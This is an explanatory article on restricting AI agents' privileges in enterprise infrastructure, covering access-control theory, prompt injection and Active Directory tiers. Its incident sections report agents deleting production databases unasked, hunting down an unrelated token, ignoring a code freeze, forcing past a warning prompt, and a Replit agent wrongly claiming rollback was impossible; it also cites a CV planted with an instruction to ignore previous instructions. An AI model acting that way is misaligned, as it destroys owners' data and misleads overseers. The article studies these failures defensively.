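# Limiting what AI agents may change in enterprise infrastructure

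## What an AI agent's privileges are and how they are limited

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as shell commands or calls to a cloud provider's interface. Organisations now run agents on their enterprise infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks, cloud accounts and identity systems that their daily work depends on. An agent might search logs for the cause of a fault, edit a configuration file, restart a service or delete a disk. Each action requires a privilege, which is permission to do a particular thing to a particular resource, and somebody has to decide which privileges the agent gets.

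Access control, the branch of computer security that deals with such decisions, took shape in the 1960s and 1970s on shared mainframes. Its early theorists worried about programs that had more authority than their job required, and about trustworthy programs that relied on tampered data. Most of their work applies to agents with little change, but a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text that a stranger planted, and nobody can list an agent's actions in advance.

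### From the model's output to a change on a server

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete old disk volumes from a test environment. The language model produces text containing the name of a tool, here a delete function, and the identifier of a volume. An ordinary program wrapped around the model parses this text (the "tool call") and turns it into a network request to the cloud provider's server. The program attaches a credential to the request, which is secret data that serves as proof of identity. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, people sign in to a web console and programs use access keys. According to AWS's documentation, the same policy applies whether a request comes through the console, command line or programming interface.

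The server now runs two checks. The first, authentication, establishes which principal the credential belongs to. A principal is any identity that a system can grant permissions to, whether a person, a program or an agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) also describes the principal as the unit of accountability. The second check, authorisation, determines whether this principal may perform this operation on this volume. If both checks succeed, the server deletes the volume.

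When an agent acts on an engineer's instruction, the server receives an operation, an identifier and a credential, but not the instruction itself, the model's reasoning or any web page the agent has read. If the model picks the identifier of a production volume, and the credential covers production as well as testing, the request passes every check the server can make. PocketOS, a software company, lost production data when a coding agent sent a deletion request of this kind. Some servers also check facts about the request, such as the network it came from, but they cannot check its purpose.

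So the limit has to be in the credential or in the rules that the server applies to it. Many services issue tokens, which are credentials with a limited set of permissions, called the token's scope. A token whose scope covers only the test environment would have stopped the wrong deletion, whatever led the model to attempt it. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* includes a role, written by Amazon for its own operations agent, that permits only one action, sending measurements to the monitoring service under one label. Narrow scopes shrink the blast radius, which is everything that one principal could damage if it errs or if an attacker takes it over.

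### Reading, changing, and changing who may change

A scope can contain three powers: reading a resource, changing it (which includes creating and deleting), and changing who is allowed to change it. Cloud providers draw nearly the same distinctions. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts every action into List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. AWS's list of actions classes detaching a policy from a user, group or role as both permissions management and writing. "Write access" here covers both changing a resource and changing the permissions on it.

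The power to change permissions matters most because it removes the limit on an agent's other powers. An agent that can write to ten databases can ruin those ten, but one that can edit permissions can ruin anything it can give itself access to, which a list of its current permissions doesn't show. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. To answer, one must check who has access to X, whether O'Hara may change that list, whether he may change the list of who may change it, and so on.

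*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, Ken Biba's 1977 MITRE study for the United States Air Force, describes how the Multics time-sharing system kept the access list for a file in the directory above it. Anyone who could modify the directory could therefore add themselves to the list. Since directories contain directories, anyone with write access near the top of the tree could reach every file below. In a modern company, the equivalent of the top directory is the control plane, the systems that control who may do what, as distinct from the systems that do the organisation's work. In networks that run on Microsoft's Active Directory, the most powerful part of the control plane is called Tier 0. It consists of the accounts, groups and machines that can directly or indirectly take control of the identity system. The chain of control ends at a root of trust, which is a key,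 account or system that others rely on for proof of identity or integrity and that nothing above it verifies.

Reading is often harmless compared with making changes, unless the agent can read secrets. An agent that can open a file containing an administrator's key effectively has the administrator's powers, regardless of its own permissions.

Approval is another route to power that a review of permissions can miss. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent may have no access to sensitive data and still hold the authority to approve someone else's access. He also proposes a formula for how far apart two actions lie in an organisation, which he calls the compositional blast radius:

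$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Here $D$ is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole company, 1 for a division, and so on), and $F$ is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Leaving $F$ aside, two resources that have only the company in common score 1/2, and two in the same division score 1/8. One agent's ability to influence another counts as serious when their combined permissions span a large enough distance. Parisel offers a theory with a worked example but no measurements, and states that the distance does not measure severity. For example, the distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, since both actions concern one resource. An organisation would still need an inventory of what each agent can destroy.

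### Least privilege

The oldest way to limit privileges is to grant fewer of them. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in its usual form, that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Current practice adds a time limit, so that the privilege ends with the task. Joint guidance from six government agencies applies the principle to AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. A less quoted reason was that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

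Least privilege was one of eight design principles in their paper, and three of the others bear directly on agents.

Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, not only the first access. For agents, a policy engine often does this checking. It is a program outside the agent that compares each request against written rules and allows or refuses it.

Separation of privilege means that an action requires authorization from two separate parties. An approval gate, which holds an action until a named person accepts it, is one form of this, provided that the agent cannot also act as the approver.

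Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should start from no access and list what it permits. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice and complain about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions leaves something open, which nobody notices in normal use. AWS follows the principle for new users, who start with no permissions and cannot even view their own access keys. A deny rule, which refuses a request even when another rule would allow it, is useful as a second barrier in case somebody later grants too much. As the only barrier, it has the same weakness as any other list of prohibitions.

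### Biba's rule against writing upward

Least privilege bases an agent's permissions on its task, so it does not identify resources that the agent should never change, however good the reason seems at the time. A no-write zone is a set of resources that agents may not change, whatever other permissions they hold, though they may be able to read some of them. The formal precursor of the no-write zone is the integrity rule in Biba's 1977 report.

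Military computer security at the time was mostly about secrecy, that is, about who may read what. Biba noticed that secrecy labels could not protect a database of interstate transport routes. A great many unimportant programs needed to read it, so it could not be secret, yet in a national emergency the logistics programs would depend on its being right. It had to be open to nearly everyone for reading and closed to nearly everyone for writing. He therefore gave each active program (a subject, $s$) and each store of information (an object, $o$) a separate integrity level $il$, and laid down that

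$$s \text{ may modify } o \text{ only if } il(o) \le il(s).$$

A less trusted subject may not write to a more trusted object. For example, according to the textbook chapter *Multilevel Security*, telephone operators want their billing system to be able to monitor the switching system without affecting it. If switching is treated as more trusted than billing, the billing system may read call records, but a fault or break-in there cannot disconnect anyone. Applying the same rule to an AI agent and the company's more trusted identity system makes the identity system a no-write zone for the agent.

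Biba actually offered three policies. They share the rule about writing and differ over reading:

- Under the *ring policy*, a subject may read anything. Checking what it reads for corruption is then the subject's own responsibility.
- The *strict integrity policy* lets a subject read an object only if $il(s) \le il(o)$. A trusted program may not read untrusted data.
- With the *low-water mark policy* a subject may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the worst thing it has read: $il'(s) = \min(il(s), il(o))$.

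Only strict integrity had much lasting influence, and it is what "the Biba model" usually means, as Young notes in *Modeling Integrity*. It is attractive because its guarantee has a short proof. Suppose information travels along a chain, with each subject $s_i$ reading object $o_i$ and then writing object $o_{i+1}$, and let $il$ denote integrity level. The write rule gives $il(o_{i+1}) \le il(s_i)$ and the read rule gives $il(s_i) \le il(o_i)$, so the level never rises along the chain. Information from a low-integrity source therefore cannot reach a high-integrity object, however many programs handle it on the way.

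Under strict integrity, an organisation can rate an agent as highly trusted, in which case the agent may change important systems but must not read customer tickets, web pages or anything else that outsiders can write to. Or it can rate the agent low, in which case the agent may read all of these but change nothing important. It cannot let the same agent read such material and change important systems, which is what most people would like.

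Biba's report contains two more conditions that designers of no-write zones can easily overlook. First, a low-integrity subject may not invoke a higher-integrity one. Otherwise, an agent that cannot edit a server directly could still change it by starting a privileged script. Second, the mechanism that enforces the policy, which Biba's generation called a reference monitor, must itself be safe from modification, so the policy engine and its rules belong inside the no-write zone.

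### Confused deputies and prompt injection

The best-known reason to hesitate before giving an agent the same privilege level as the engineer it works for, even if the engineer is trustworthy, comes from a story about a compiler. Hardy (1988) tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* and calls it nearly true.

The compiler ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and could not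 specify which to use for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and authorise their holder to use it. To send debugging output to the billing file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which he didn't have.

An agent also acts with the authority of the person or organisation that deployed it, while reading text from many other people. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that causes the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. With an infrastructure agent, an attacker might hide a request for a new administrator account in a log entry or a bug report.

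This works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence and computes each next token from the whole, even if an application marks some of the input as instructions and some as data. *AgentSecBench* (2026) sets this out formally. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew the connection to Hardy in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack in which a database executes as a command something a visitor typed into a form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no such separation, and the NCSC's author, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap.

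Hardy's remedy, capabilities, only partly works for AI agents. Capabilities let a program specify whose authority it is using, but the program must be able to distinguish between the parties it acts for. A model that has mixed the engineer's request with a stranger's text cannot do this reliably. Withholding a capability still works, though. If nobody gives the agent a capability for the billing file, injected text cannot make the agent use one.

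An agent that reads untrusted text should count as less trusted than the person it serves, because its actions depend on everything in its input, not only on that person's words. An engineer's privileges are based on a judgement about the engineer, which covers only part of what the agent does. Several research systems from 2026 turn this into a rule that is essentially Biba's low-water mark. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states it most directly: when a model reads untrusted data, its privilege should drop to that of the data's source. In *ClawMMU* (2026), anything an agent stores in memory inherits the lowest authority among the inputs it came from. *SPA* (2026) describes an approach that puts a combined label on everything the planning model has seen and blocks tool calls that the label does not support.

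In 1977 Biba called the low-water mark policy's behaviour "disagreeable", because a program could lock itself out of its own work by reading the wrong file and could recover only by being restarted. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with agents in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Clearing an agent's context before each new task is secure, they write, but the agent loses what it had learned. They also warn against treating every outside instruction as an attack. An agent needs a tool's documentation, for example, which is outside text that changes what the agent does.

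### Why an agent is not an ordinary service account

Programs had their own identities long before AI agents existed. A service account is a principal that belongs to a program, such as a job that copies a database to a backup store every night. Many of the tools used to manage service accounts also apply to agents, because both have credentials, scopes and logs.

The backup job and the agent differ in how people can decide what permissions each account needs. The backup job runs fixed code, so an engineer can read it, see that it reads one database and writes to one store, and grant exactly that access. Any surplus permission normally goes unused unless an attacker takes over the program. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect puts together a new one for each task. Their example is an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in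 GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request, and the right policy changes again when the user next asks for a summary of the issue. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, likewise expect manually written access policies to become outdated quickly.

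An unnecessary permission is therefore worse on an agent than on a backup job, because the model can choose to use it at any step, even without an attacker. The same is true of credentials that nobody meant to give the agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes an agent that loads credentials from a settings file while debugging a program and later includes them in an email. An agent with a command line could also log in with them. Least privilege for an agent therefore has to cover every credential it can reach, not just the token an administrator issued to it.

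Testing also gives less assurance for an AI agent than for a backup job, which does much the same thing every night, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Training a model never to do something helps by lowering the odds that it will. But a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an illustration used by Christodorescu and colleagues, still leaves an attacker the remaining 1% to look for. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports an NCSC author's warning that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

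### Five kinds of limit

An organisation that accepts this reasoning can choose from five main kinds of limit that hold whatever the model outputs. Administrative tiers rank accounts and machines by how much of the organisation they could take over, and keep the lower ranks from controlling the higher. Closed roles are sets of powerful permissions that an identity provider will not assign to agents, even if an administrator asks. Deny rules apply when an agent makes a request, and override any permission granted by mistake. Separated networks leave an agent with no route to a machine, even if it has a valid password for that machine. Finally, an organisation can protect the few keys on which all other proofs of identity depend by keeping them in hardware that works only when people are there to operate it.

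## Production systems deleted by coding agents

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had been working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. By the end of the afternoon, the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

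Two accounts, from parties with opposite interests, cover what happened. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his on X the next day, while the data was still missing. Railway, which hosted the database, replied the following Tuesday through one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Put together, they give this sequence:

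1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token for this, so it searched and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's programming interface (API), containing the token, the delete operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume.
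5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared along with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Neither he nor Abdelwahab explains how a production volume's identifier came up in a staging task.

### How much data PocketOS got back

Reports of the damage conflict mainly because they rely on statements from different days. On the Saturday, Crane wrote that PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some later accounts still describe the situation on that Saturday. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, states that PocketOS permanently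 lost some recent data. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss".

Both parties have since said that Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with all its data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane told followers Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and that Cooper confirmed the figure to ABC News. The 30 minutes ran from Cooper's contact with Crane, who had by then waited more than 30 hours to learn whether recovery was possible. PocketOS therefore probably lost about two days of normal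 operation and little or no data.

The recovery depended on "disaster backups", copies that Railway says it keeps offsite in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. It is unclear how much other customers can rely on them. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported on Railway's support forum deleting the wrong production volume through the same API operation. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. In May, Railway's support bot told another customer, in the thread *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, that the company has no internal snapshots of customers' databases. The bot may have been wrong, but customers can't base a recovery plan on backups that they cannot see or restore and that Railway's own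 support channel denies having.

### Token scope and the staging boundary

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively root, able to do anything, and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (which can be narrowed to a single environment), and specific permissions that a user grants to an outside application at login. The PocketOS token had account scope, the broadest, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page made this easy to choose by accident.

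Both complaints have some merit. Railway's three kinds of token differ in where they work but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not in which operations they allow. A token for managing a production service's domains needs access to the production project, so it can presumably delete the project's volumes too. The narrowest token Crane could have picked for his purpose might therefore still have allowed the deletion. A token limited to domain operations would have prevented it, and Crane asks for tokens that can be limited by operation, environment and resource.

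Limiting the agent to the permissions of the user it represented would not have helped, because Crane was entitled to delete his own production volume and the agent never exceeded his permissions. Halamish and Tokarev make this popular recommendation, and ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interview with Crane by a company that sells software for controlling agents, draws nearly the same lesson.

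Staging and production were separate environments on Railway, and an administrator can mark an environment as restricted so that other team members cannot view its variables or logs. But an account-wide token works in both environments, and a file on the user's own machine contained one. Separating environments limits an agent only to the extent that the credentials it can find are also separate. ServiceNow notes that the token was not in a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and gives them only to authorised programs. If the agent had been unable to reach any production credential, the deletion request would have failed regardless of which token scopes Railway offered. Keeping those credentials out of reach was probably the easiest limit for PocketOS to adopt, and it required nothing from Railway, but it works only if the agent cannot query the secrets manager under its user's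 identity.

### Soft deletion and isolated backups

Soft deletion hides a resource and schedules its erasure for later, so the owner can restore it until the deadline passes. Railway already did this, with a 48-hour window, for volumes that people deleted through its web dashboard, but its API erased volumes at once. Cooper described the operation the agent used as a legacy endpoint that lacked the delay, but the employee who answered antjanlaban quoted API documentation warning that the operation permanently deletes the volume and all its data.

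Within days, Railway made deletions through the API wait 48 hours too, and it now also delays deleting the backups. A staff reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* also confirms the API delay. If these delays had been in place on 24 April, the database would still have gone offline. But Crane noticed and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he could have undone the deletion himself, and PocketOS would have been down for minutes.

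The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days, which is likely for a busy production database and much less so for an archive. It also covers only one way of destroying data. A forum reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, offers the 48-hour restoration link for a deleted volume, but apparently not for one that the customer has wiped without deleting. A command sent to the database itself, such as one that drops a table, leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore.

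Crane's sharpest criticism of Railway was that it stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab described the problem more mildly, saying that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, a customer trying to restore data on a Saturday morning could not use them. Railway's documentation had listed the problem as a known caveat in February 2026. Before the incident, a customer, tlonny, who feared wiping production by mistake, had asked for a workaround in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. In August 2026, Railway's documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and told customers to export their data separately.

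An isolated backup is stored apart from the original, so that deleting one leaves the other. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes this for NetApp volumes, whose copies go into a separate backup vault and can be restored to a new volume after the original is gone. But if the credential that deletes the volume can also empty the vault, an agent with that credential can delete both copies. An isolated backup would not have kept PocketOS online, and anything written since the last copy would have been lost. With the daily backups that Railway offers, that loss would have been at most about 24 hours of bookings, whereas the backup Crane actually had was missing three months.

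### Railway's other changes

Railway now steers agents towards routes it designed for them. Its own agent, built into the dashboard, can only stage destructive changes, which the user must then apply. This safeguard seems to have worked in at least one case. In May a customer reported that Railway's agent had erased a production volume it suspected of being corrupted (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). The support bot pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed both the removal and the replacement volume as "Discarded", so neither had taken effect.

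Railway offers a server that lets outside agents such as Cursor manage projects with short-lived tokens, limited to the workspaces and projects the user selects. Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot go rogue because this server has a fixed set of tools. That depends on which tools are in the set, since one delete operation was enough to do the damage at PocketOS. After the incident, Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails as topical, but its two policies at the time restricted public domains and public network proxies, not deletion.

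### The agent's "confession"

Much of the publicity came from the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as an admission on the record.

The agent's explanation is better treated as generated text. A language model asked to explain an action composes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and an angry question. That explanation need not match the computation that led to the earlier request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises skepticism for the same reason. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the text came from the original session or from a new one interpreting events afterwards, and recommended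 relying on session logs.

The wording is another reason for caution, because the rule the agent quotes against itself bans destructive *git* commands, such as forcing changes onto a shared code repository. Deleting a volume through a hosting provider's API is not a git command, although ServiceNow reports that the project's rules file also banned unrequested destructive commands in general. The reply shows that the model had such rules available and could reproduce them, but not that it weighed them before acting.

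Whether or not the agent's account of itself is accurate, the rules did not stop it. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own were both text in the model's input, and the agent sent the request anyway. Crane concludes that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits. He also cites an earlier failure of Plan Mode, a stronger-sounding Cursor safeguard meant to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, an agent deleted files despite an explicit instruction to run nothing, and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025.

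### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent made by Replit erased a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's service builds and hosts software from written requests, and SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an application with the agent for more than a week. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. He described the events on X as they happened.

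Replit's agent was developing the application against the live database, so it already had write access to production and did not need to find an access token. The code freeze was an instruction in a conversation and did not remove that access. Separate databases for development and production would have prevented the loss, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would introduce them automatically.

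Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state. This shortened the damage but could not prevent it. He tried the rollback even though the agent had told him it could not work in this case. Had he believed the agent, he would have given up on recoverable data, which is a more practical reason not to trust an agent's statements after an accident than doubts about its motives.

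The OWASP foundation publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its 2026 list for AI agents includes the Replit failure as a case with no attacker, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*.

### Amazon's Kiro and a disputed cause

In the third case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing unnamed Amazon employees, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in December 2025. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Halamish and Tokarev, summarising press coverage, write that this caused an outage of roughly 13 hours in the systems customers use to analyse their cloud costs. They also mention a second disruption linked to an Amazon AI tool.

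Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader access than intended. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected only one service in one region, and denied that a second event had affected AWS. It also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

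The press account and the rebuttal are compatible on the main point. An agent can delete and recreate an environment only if its role permits this, so a correctly configured role would have prevented the interruption. A second engineer would also have prevented it by refusing the access, and a fast way to restore the old environment would have shortened it. Amazon is also right that people make the same mistake. The post by antjanlaban about the wrong Railway volume, for example, does not mention an agent. But Amazon's argument does not show whether an engineer with the same excessive role would have chosen to delete a working environment to repair it. The answer affects how much unneeded access a company can tolerate, but outsiders do not have the logs they would need to determine how much Kiro contributed in December.

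### Cyera's 188 cases

Three incidents cannot show how common such failures are. In the largest public attempt to collect them, Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, OECD trackers, research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. *I Asked an AI Agent to Help*, a post by one of the collectors writing as MrsBotatoPotato, also lists GitHub issues (users' public bug reports) as a source. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases of damage relevant to enterprises, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

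The figure of 188 is less firm than it looks. Elsewhere in the same study it is the number of cases that involved corporate production environments, and MrsBotatoPotato uses it that way too. These are different properties, and a case can have either without the other. The published categories do not settle the matter:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails, privilege escalation | 59 |
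| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 |
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Disruption of services and physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption of data or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

They add up to 218, not 188 or 344. The examples include stalled robotaxis, a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital, a user's wiped Windows drive, and customer records that a company had left in a publicly accessible database. Many of these have little to do with an agent's privileges on enterprise infrastructure.

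The collection does show that agents from several makers have destroyed things without an attacker's help, and it usefully catalogues how. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the deletions overwhelmingly to coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. A Russian news site, РИАМО, in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, reports Cyera's estimate that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. That is a judgement about what would have happened, and it depends on the kind of confirmation, which can only serve as an approval gate if the agent cannot supply it or switch it off. MrsBotatoPotato mentions an agent that added `--force` to a command, which skipped the database's warning prompt, and then destroyed production tables.

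No failure rate follows from any of this. Write $N$ for the number of tasks that agents carry out with access to something valuable, $p$ for the chance that a task ends in damage, and $r$ for the chance that somebody reports the damage publicly and the collectors find it. The expected number of collected cases is then

$$C = N \cdot p \cdot r$$

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) gives a value for $C$ but not for the other three quantities. It reports only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Cyera links the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is an increase in $N$. Press interest would raise $r$. The count could therefore climb steeply even while each task became safer. The proportions between categories also don't carry over to all incidents, because $r$ differs between them. A missing database is hard to hide, while Cyera expects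 that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or quietly reversed permission changes. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, because the paper belongs to a series promoting the launch of its product for supervising agents.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 65% of organisations had experienced a security incident because of AI agents in the previous twelve months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The figure is a share of organisations, not tasks, so a company with one mishap in a million tasks counts the same as a company with one in ten. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* adds that 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026, and that Token Security, another vendor in this market, commissioned the work. The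 respondents' answers about their own controls are perhaps more informative than the 65% figure. When an agent exceeds its defined scope, 38% require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically.

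## Administrative tiers in Active Directory

The agents at PocketOS, SaaStr and Amazon each damaged one system. An agent that controlled a company's identity system could damage nearly all of the company's systems, because they rely on the identity system to check who is making a request and what that person may do. In enterprise networks, the identity system is usually Microsoft's Active Directory. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), issued with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes it as the most widely used system of its kind in the world.

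Active Directory is a database of users, computers, groups and other resources. The users and machines it manages form a domain, and the servers that run it are called domain controllers. When an employee signs in to a laptop, a domain controller checks the password and issues encrypted tickets, which the laptop presents to file servers and other services. Administrators also use the directory to send settings, known as Group Policy, to the machines in the domain. Someone who controls the directory can therefore reset any password, put any account into any group and reconfigure any machine. This control often extends to cloud systems through a link to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service.

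A domain controller's database file, `ntds.dit`, also contains a password hash (a scrambled value computed from the password) for every user and computer. Where administrators have left an older sign-in protocol called NTLM switched on, Windows accepts the hash itself as proof of identity, so a thief who copies the file can sign in as anyone without working out their password.

### Three tiers and a rule about logging on

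Microsoft's answer was to divide administrators according to what they manage. The table shows the original tiers and what replaced them.

| Tier | What its administrators manage | Where they may not log on | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The identity system | Enterprise servers and user workstations | Control plane |
| 1 | Enterprise servers and applications | User workstations | Management plane and data/workload plane |
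| 2 | User workstations | Servers and domain controllers, which they have no right to administer | Access pathways for users, applications and agents |

Administrative tiers keep the most trusted accounts off the least important machines, because a Windows machine stores the credentials of whoever logs on to it, and anyone with administrator rights on the machine can extract them. Devore (2025) illustrates this in *Active Directory Hardening Series* with a domain administrator, Joe, who keeps his account in a credential vault. An attacker breaks into a file server at 3 a.m. At 9 Joe takes his account out of the vault, using multi-factor authentication, and at 11 he logs on to the file server to adjust some permissions. A minute later the attacker has his password hash, and by 11:30 has copied the credentials of every user in the domain. The vault protected the account only until Joe used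 it. If he had kept a separate account for managing servers, the attacker would have captured that one instead of his domain administrator account. An AI agent with administrator rights on the file server would have had the same access to Joe's hash as the attacker.

The rule therefore requires several accounts per person. In *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, Microsoft field engineer Loder (2017) counts up to four: one for email and web browsing, and one for each tier.

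The Australian Signals Directorate adds that lower tiers may use the services of higher tiers but never control them, and that higher tiers may not use the services of lower ones. This is close to Biba's strict integrity policy. For example, a workstation can use a domain controller to check a password, but a domain controller must not depend on anything a workstation administrator can alter.

Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* now restricts the original model to isolated Active Directory networks. For companies that also use cloud services, Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* widens Tier 0 into a control plane that covers all access decisions, including network controls where older equipment supports no better option. It keeps the ban on controlling a higher plane from a lower one. The current version, *Design an enterprise access architecture*, adds AI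 agents to the list of things that need access, whether they act for a user or under their own identities. It is explicitly not an implementation guide, so it doesn't specify which logon settings an agent should have.

### Which systems belong to Tier 0

Microsoft's original definition of Tier 0, which Loder reproduces, begins with "Direct Control of enterprise identities in the environment." It then includes every account, group or other asset with direct or indirect administrative control of the directory, its domain controllers "and all the assets in it". Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023), in *What is Tier Zero — Part 1*, find this too vague to apply. They ask whether control must be direct, as in the first sentence, or may be indirect, as in the second, and whether a principal that controls every asset but one belongs in Tier 0. Their employer, SpecterOps, needs a definition that software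 can apply because it makes BloodHound, a program that maps who controls what in a directory.

One proposed definition of Tier Zero is "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security ...". A security dependency is anything whose security the asset relies on, such as the hardware a domain controller runs on. Control is any relationship that can help somebody compromise an asset or stop it working. It carries over, so if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C.

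The wording matters for, say, an identity management system that creates and removes user accounts in part of the directory but has no control over the domain controllers. Loder's answer to whether it belongs in Tier 0 is "maybe". Knudsen and colleagues propose a definition that includes it, because it controls enterprise identities. Read literally, though, their definition might also include a help-desk account that only resets ordinary employees' passwords, a job that companies may well want to give an agent. Each company still has to decide where to draw its own boundary.

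Several kinds of system belong in Tier 0 under either definition but are easy to miss:

- *Backup servers* hold copies of domain controllers, password hashes included. The Australian Signals Directorate puts both the servers and the people who administer them in Tier 0, and warns that backups may be an easier way to reach `ntds.dit` than the domain controllers themselves.
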